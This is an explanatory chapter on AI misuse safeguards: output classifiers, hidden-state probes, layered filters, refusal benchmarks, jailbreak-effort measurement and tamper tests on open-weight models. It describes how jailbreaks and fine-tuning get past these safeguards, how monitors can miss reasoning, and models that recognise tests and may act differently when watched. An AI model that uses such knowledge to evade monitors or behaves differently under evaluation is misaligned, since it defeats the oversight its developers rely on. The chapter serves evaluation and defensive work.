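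A capable model can still do well on the risks its developer chooses to address. Black Forest Labs hired a company called Cinder to test FLUX.2 and competing open-weight models with about 3,800 prompts aimed at CSAM and sexual images of real people. Human reviewers classified the results. The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, and training after pretraining had cut their failures by 77% to 98%. The published results give each model's failures only relative to those of the worst model, so outsiders cannot tell how often FLUX.2 failed.

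## Filters and monitors placed around a model

A company that hosts its own model can check every request and answer, so it does not have to rely only on the safeguards built into the model. It usually does this with a classifier similar to those that filter training data, but run whenever someone uses the product. The classifier estimates the probability that content is prohibited, and the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer if that probability passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more prohibited content but also blocks more harmless requests.

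### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to recognise requests and answers about weapons. The method starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define prohibited and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the prohibited categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and a language model generates new attacks. The training set also includes harmless requests collected from contractors.

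One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore stop a harmful answer partway through, and users don't have to wait for the whole text to be checked.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 of them actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up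 to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with rules on chemical weapons only. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but they never attacked the version with the low refusal rate.

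### Monitors that read hidden states

The answer classifier in this design did not see the request, so it could pass an answer that looked harmless out of context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This took about 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a monitor in front of it that uses much less compute and reads the main model's hidden states instead of the text.

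A text classifier has to process the whole conversation with its own network, while a monitor of hidden states reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned number in *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, (2, −1), with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability 0.82. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model. During training, it averages the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion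 operations.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. In the final system, the probe runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

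| System | Cost relative to older design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

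The new design clearly uses much less computation. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. Even if the new design were no more secure, that many attempts would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules, the questions and the guarded models also changed between rounds. The new design explains little of the drop in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues highlight, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

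Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. However, getting past a filter can make the model less capable. Two attacks on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

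### Turning internal activity into words

A probe can detect only what its developer trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built by Anthropic researchers, that describes hidden states in ordinary language. One model turns a hidden state into a description, and another rebuilds the hidden state from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly check whether the description is true. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions contained signs that the model was treating some situations as tests, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

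The main purpose of such tools is to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, not by its users. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly, because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. A monitor that reads only their written reasoning may therefore miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

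### False alarms when prohibited requests are rare

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are prohibited. A filter that catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others stops 95 prohibited requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. If each flagged request came from a different user, a company that banned every flagged user would ban about 105 innocent people for each person who made a prohibited request.

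A second classifier can remove most of these errors. Suppose the system sends the 10,095 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of blocking them immediately. If that classifier recognises 95% of the prohibited requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 90 prohibited requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half its blocks are now correct. But the system misses ten prohibited requests instead of five, because it blocks a request only when both classifiers flag it.

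The developer can recover the lost five by having the first check pass more requests to the second classifier. In the last row of the table, the first check flags 99% of prohibited requests and 5% of the rest. The second classifier then correctly flags 96% of the prohibited requests it receives and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Prohibited requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Traffic sent to the second classifier |
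|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 10,000 | None |
| Strict first check, then second classifier | 90 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Loose first check, then second classifier | 95 | 1,000 | 5% |

The loose design resembles Anthropic's, whose probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone. The error rates in the example are harder to achieve than they look, because the only harmless requests that reach the second classifier are those the first has wrongly flagged. At Anthropic's measured refusal rate of 0.05%, 10 million requests would still lead to 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were prohibited, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

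### What a separate filter makes easier

A developer can change a filter without changing the model, and if it only wants to move a threshold, it can do so overnight. After the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that its biology classifier was blocking too many harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version still blocks harmful requests and research that could be used for both good and harm, but it blocks many fewer harmless requests.

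Outsiders and internal teams can also test a filter separately from the model it guards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set a goal of building an automated system that finds at least as many serious weaknesses in the company's weapons classifiers as hundreds of bounty hunters combined. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met this goal, after comparing the system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A company can repeat such a test whenever it updates the classifier.

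A model's weights are the same for everyone, but a company can apply different filters to different customers. It might let a vetted virology laboratory ask questions that it blocks for the public. Customers also differ in how much of their data the company may keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that looks for misuse spread over many requests from businesses whose conversations Anthropic does not store. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

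Misuse of this kind is hard to stop one request at a time, because each request may be harmless on its own. A company that hosts a model can review an account's whole history, close the account and warn others. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed information to the authorities and other companies. Refusal training can't do any of this, because the user can try again after a refusal.

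### What a filter may not understand

All these advantages disappear once someone else runs the model, as happens with every open-weight release.

A hosted filter has a different weakness. It may fail to interpret a request that the main model interprets correctly, because it has to use little compute and is therefore usually the smaller model. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks than smaller ones trained on the same data.

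*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this concern. The theorem covers filters that read each request, must let nearly all innocent ones through, and must run significantly faster than the model. The developer may query the model freely while building the filter, but the filter cannot look inside the model while screening requests. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time, however many computers they use. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

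According to the theorem, under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model and a source of harmful requests for which no such filter can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The filter fails because it lacks the time for a calculation that the model can do. The theorem shows only that such a model could exist, and Ball and colleagues built theirs specially for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them.

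A related theorem covers filters on a model's answers. The proof constructs a model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This matters most for answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

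Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe, which is too strong a claim about current products. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that works for every possible model, but they do not show how often a filter fails on an ordinarily trained one. The theorems also do not rule out probes, which read the model's internals, and the basic theorem does not cover request filters as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues have further results for stronger filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with malicious users through secret or public keys. The researchers also ask why anyone would trust such a powerful filter more than the model itself.

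Anthropic has a practical method in which the model that responds to users also checks their conversations for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation. The model returns the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

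When a model assesses its own conversations, the filter is as capable as the model it checks. But the assessment comes after the reply, so it helps find misuse rather than prevent the first harmful answer. At a 1% false-positive rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 flags, far too many for people to read without the priority scores. The figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

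### Layers that fail together

Since every safeguard misses something, developers combine several. Sharma and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the stack may have no hole all the way through. This works only if the safeguards don't all miss the same things.

Suppose refusal training, a request filter and an answer filter each fail against 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. All three then fail against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or 100 out of 100,000.

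Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a language that none of the three layers can handle, so these attacks always succeed. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so it must fail on about 5.3% of the remaining attacks (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10). If the layers fail independently on those, all three fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501 of cases, or about 5,010 out of 100,000 attacks. That is about 50 times as many as before, even though testing each layer separately would give the same results.

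The combined failure rate is the first layer's failure rate multiplied by the second layer's failure rate on the attacks that got past the first, and so on. A developer can measure this only by testing the layers together. Sharma and colleagues did so on a sample of attacks from their bounty programme. About 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% after they added a request classifier, and 0.5% with an answer classifier as well. The answer classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the other two layers.

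The same assumption can make a long attack look harder than it is. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model of a weapons project, only as an illustration, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and the steps are independent. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak breaks this assumption, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards at one step can probably get past them at the others.

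Different kinds of safeguard are less likely to share a weakness. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on recorded attacks, their probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. But extra layers add false alarms if any one of them can block a request. Three independent filters that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests would together block about 30,000 out of 10 million.

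Layers can also fail together without an attack. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a software setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers for contractors who rated its models, along with the logging that recorded flagged conversations for review. Both were off from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors and its own teams had sent through the affected systems. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing.

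## Measuring how reliably a model refuses

A refusal test sends a model many requests for prohibited content and counts how often the model supplies it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from start to finish. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, uses the test to grade chatbots.

### From a written policy to a grade

AILuminate is based on a written policy covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate and breaches of privacy. An answer may describe chemical or nuclear weapons, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. The wording of the policy determines what a good score means. Medical, legal and financial advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not it is correct, so a chatbot could score well in this category while giving bad advice.

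Three companies wrote most of the prompts. The official set has 12,000, with 1,000 for each hazard, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers can't train their models on it. Developers can practise on a second set of the same size. Half the prompts ask for harmful content directly, and the rest imitate users who know a little about safeguards and might, for instance, claim to be safety researchers. Each test is one message in English and one answer.

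Several language models then judge each answer against the policy. MLCommons trained some of these judges on sample answers, each labeled with the majority view of three human raters. MLCommons also keeps the judges secret, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter answers and get a perfect score with an imperfect product. The judges assess the answer rather than the request, so a harmless reply to a harmful request passes even if the model doesn't refuse.

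The score is the percentage of answers that break the policy. "Excellent" requires at most 0.1%, or 12 answers out of 12,000. The other grades compare the chatbot with a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best small open models. A "Good" score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score. On the scale that accompanies MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test with hostile prompts, a chatbot earns a "Good" if the judges find that between 7.7% and 23.1% of its answers break the policy.

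### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that refused every request would be graded "Excellent" on AILuminate. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a model to refuse the topics in the test, and it can ban those that do. An over-refusal test would detect such a model because it sends harmless requests and counts refusals. But on its own it is just as easy to game, since a model that answers every request, however harmful, gets a perfect score.

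The invented figures below show how five models might do on both kinds of test.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests with alarming words refused | Everyday requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuses when it sees alarming words | 90% | 80% | 1% |
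| Responds to the purpose of the request | 90% | 5% | 1% |

Each of the first three models has the same refusal rate in every column because it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The last two look identical if the over-refusal test contains only everyday requests, such as recipes. A useful test therefore needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes BioTIER, a test that includes both hazardous and harmless biology questions. China's release rules set a pass mark for each kind of test.

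Results can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with an ordinary account would measure only how the model treats ordinary users.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model has the same small chance *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

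(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the model might fail as often as once in 1,000 attempts. With the 1,000 prompts that AILuminate has for each hazard, even a perfect result leaves a bound of 0.3%. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a failure.

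Even a model with a failure rate of 0.1% is likely to fail eventually if a user keeps trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Someone running an open-weight model has no account that can be banned and can use a program to make the attempts overnight.

Trials are often not independent. Models choose their words partly at random, so testers may send each prompt several times. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts 30 times each and sees no failures. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Real models usually fall between these two cases. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests of an image generator, a few prompts produced an unsafe picture every time and many more did so occasionally.

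An average failure rate can also hide how a model's failures are spread across prompts. One model might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. If a user tries each prompt 100 times, the first model will fail at least once on about 63% of prompts, and the second on only 1%. Testers should therefore report both the average and the share of prompts on which the model fails at least once in a fixed number of tries.

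### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the judge flags a share *q* of all answers, the true share of harmful ones is

(*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of answers as harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge flags about 102 of the 114 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

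The correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If specificity were 99%, the same 3% flagged rate would mean a true rate of 2.2%, and at 97% it would mean zero. To measure a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point, a tester needs about 3,000 answers that people have labelled harmless. It may be easier to have people read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed. In a test the size of AILuminate, a 3% rate would mean 360 flagged answers to read.

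Ghosh and colleagues think judge error is the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's grades. They designed the judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless ones. If the judges flagged just 2% of harmless answers, a flawless chatbot would score 2%, 20 times the limit for "Excellent". Comparing each chatbot with a reference scored by the same judges cancels out much of this error, but the remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade. MLCommons says the judge's error rates in its newer jailbreak test are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

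Judges can also disagree about what counts as harmful, as did the four image judges in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments. The formula can't resolve this disagreement, because sensitivity and specificity are undefined until someone decides which answers are harmful.

### Attackers who choose their prompts

The statistics above assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. But a persistent attacker looks for the unusual prompts that work and learns from each refusal. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the company PRISM Eval used a program to improve its prompts, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so a fixed list of attacks can miss those that work on a particular model.

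Even a fixed list of attacks can make systems perform worse. MLCommons tested 39 systems with ordinary harmful prompts and then with a standard set of attacks. None was graded "Excellent" on the ordinary prompts. Under attack, 29 systems dropped by one grade, six dropped by two and four kept the same grade. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the same judge scored both runs, so a change of judge cannot account for the difference.

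Developers also test against known attacks. On its own set of cyber attacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but someone who finds one attack that works can reuse it and share it.

Evaluators therefore also report how long it takes an expert to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Finding one for biological misuse took them 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one.

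A refusal rate would not show this difference, because both models eventually failed. But seven hours is still less than a working day. Effort also varies with the subject, and Davies reports that it took five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were barely harder to break, and he attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards.

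A test in which nobody succeeds also gives a lower bound on the average effort needed to find a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak for its newest classifier system in 1,736 hours. If testers found such jailbreaks at a steady rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 3 / 1,736 per hour, or about one every 580 hours. But the rate depends on the testers' skill, and it probably rises as they learn how the system works.

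Expert hours may also become a less useful unit as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. This monetary cost can include both people's time and computing, although it will also fall as attack tools improve.

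### Passing or failing for the wrong reasons

A test of dangerous knowledge can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, the biology test from the filtering and unlearning experiments, random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that scored 46% might therefore know nothing about the subject, and a developer who expected successful unlearning to lower the score to 25% would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

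To limit guessing, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that were easiest to guess and hid the answer options in one version of the test. SecureBio also revised its virology test to make shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the old and new versions of the virology test, so shortcuts probably don't explain its high score.

Refusals can have the opposite effect and make a model appear to lack knowledge. SecureBio therefore leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores. The scores measure how well the model does on the questions it answers, rather than how much help a member of the public would get.

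A model can also pass a refusal test because it is not capable enough to understand the request. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot study with pictures in which one prompt combined an image of a bleach bottle with the question "Should I drink this?" Some open models gave safe answers only because they had misunderstood the request, which the researchers call "safe by accident". A more capable successor with the same safeguards could do worse.

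### Models that notice they are being tested

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment included remarks that it might be being tested, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but said that more realistic tests were urgently needed. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more such signs in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

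These findings come mainly from tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests. Its effect on refusal tests is harder to predict. A model might refuse more often because it expects someone to grade its answer, or less often because it thinks the danger isn't real.

The first possibility would weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a model always refuses when it recognises a test, and it recognises 41.1% of tests. Only about 1,770 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it treats real users, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. If it recognised 95% of tests, only 150 trials would count and the bound would be 2%. Testers can't determine the true share from transcripts alone, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic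 found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 using a tool that describes hidden states.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, it added a caution about its alignment tests, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

### The same test with the filters off

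A test of a finished product measures the model and its filters together. To find out how much of the safety is built in, a tester can run the same prompts with the filters switched off. SecureBio did this before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. It compared versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards, though OpenAI updated one version during the testing. One of SecureBio's tests asks the model to evade the screening that keeps companies from making dangerous DNA to order.

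| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All production safeguards on | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards in the model or the system | 0% |

With the classifiers on, the product refused every request throughout the assessment, so a test of the product alone would have missed that the first version had almost no built-in refusals for this task. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request even with their classifiers off. The version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, so the refusals in the other versions came from safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

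The first version was somewhat less harmful than the 2.1% figure suggests, because in some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio warns that a user could still apply some of that help to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. The updated model's perfect score shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour on this test. Since the company knew which test the model had failed, results on other tasks would be better evidence that the fix works more widely.

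The distinction also matters when comparing models. AILuminate tests some systems through their developers' APIs, which may include filters, and others as open-weight models that may run without them. A closed product with weaker built-in safeguards could therefore get a better grade than an open model. MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to keep the weights, system prompt and safety features used in the test, so the grade applies only to that combination.

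Anyone can test an open-weight model without filters, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to do the same with a closed one. Even then, they test the weights as the developer left them, but someone who obtains the weights can train them further.

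## Testing whether safety survives changes to the model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it measured how additional training could change the model's results on a safety test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model initially scored about zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply with requests and to do well at biology, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

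The released model would have scored perfectly on those questions in a prompt test. In a tamper test, evaluators change the model in ways an attacker might and measure how much of the unwanted capability comes back.

### What a tamper test has to specify

The result of a test of whether safeguards survive changes to the model means little without a stated budget of data, training steps and money for making those changes. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.

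A test also needs to cover several kinds of change to the model. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, such as deleting some of the weights, storing weights less precisely and merging two models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 conference, points out that someone running a model privately may not need to change the weights, because altering the model's hidden states during use takes far fewer resources.

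The tester then has to check that the altered model is still capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, with an automatic search for the most damaging settings. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and counted an attack only if the model's general-knowledge score fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could pick a model that had lost much of its ability. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3 8B's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, every model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but in a few trial runs, models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to tamper with.

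Finally, the tester needs a comparison with a model that never had the safeguard, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, shows. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, then tested each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives scores for four of the methods on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

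| Version of Llama 3 8B | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation quality before attack, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking lowered the score by 44 points. The best prompt attack recovered 2 of those points, while the best tampering attack recovered 40 (91%). No fine-tuning attack ran for more than 16 steps. TAR held up much better, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

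A true comparison model is expensive to train when the safeguard was added during pretraining. Wallace and colleagues instead compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way. Once trained not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have achieved little. The models also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a matched pair would give.

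### Reading an effort curve

An effort curve shows how much of a capability has returned after a given amount of fine-tuning. In an example with invented figures, a developer applies safeguard A to one copy of a model and safeguard B to another, and leaves a third copy unprotected. A tester fine-tunes all three on the same material and gives them multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

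| Fine-tuning steps | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| 10 | 29% | 25% | 65% |
| 100 | 45% | 29% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 45% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 61% | 67% |

The safeguards look identical at the start. The model with safeguard A reaches 45%, halfway between 25% and 65%, after 100 steps, and the model with B reaches it after 1,000, so B takes ten times as much effort to undo. A tester who measured only after 10 steps, or only after 10,000, would find a gap of 4 points and might call the two equally good. The tester therefore has to report the whole curve, or at least the effort needed to reach a level chosen in advance.

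The last column distinguishes recovery from new learning. The unprotected model had no safeguard to undo, so the 2 points it gained by the end came from what it learned from the fine-tuning material. If it had gained 20 points, much of the rise in the other columns might also be new learning.

Steps are a poor unit for policymakers because the cost of a step depends on the size of the model and the amount of text in each step. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the longest fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $200 for 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues estimated about $50 for the same runs. Even at the higher figure, undoing safeguard A would cost $2 in computing and undoing B would cost $20. B is ten times as durable, but the difference would hardly deter anyone who already had suitable data.

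The forum post also points out that an attacker would never pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch, and that both costs are falling. If computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, a safeguard that must still cost $10,000 to undo in three years has to cost about $27,000 to undo today. If better algorithms also lower costs, for a combined factor of 4.2 each year, it has to cost about $740,000 today. These are rough extrapolations, and progress in training new models may not make fine-tuning cheaper at the same rate.

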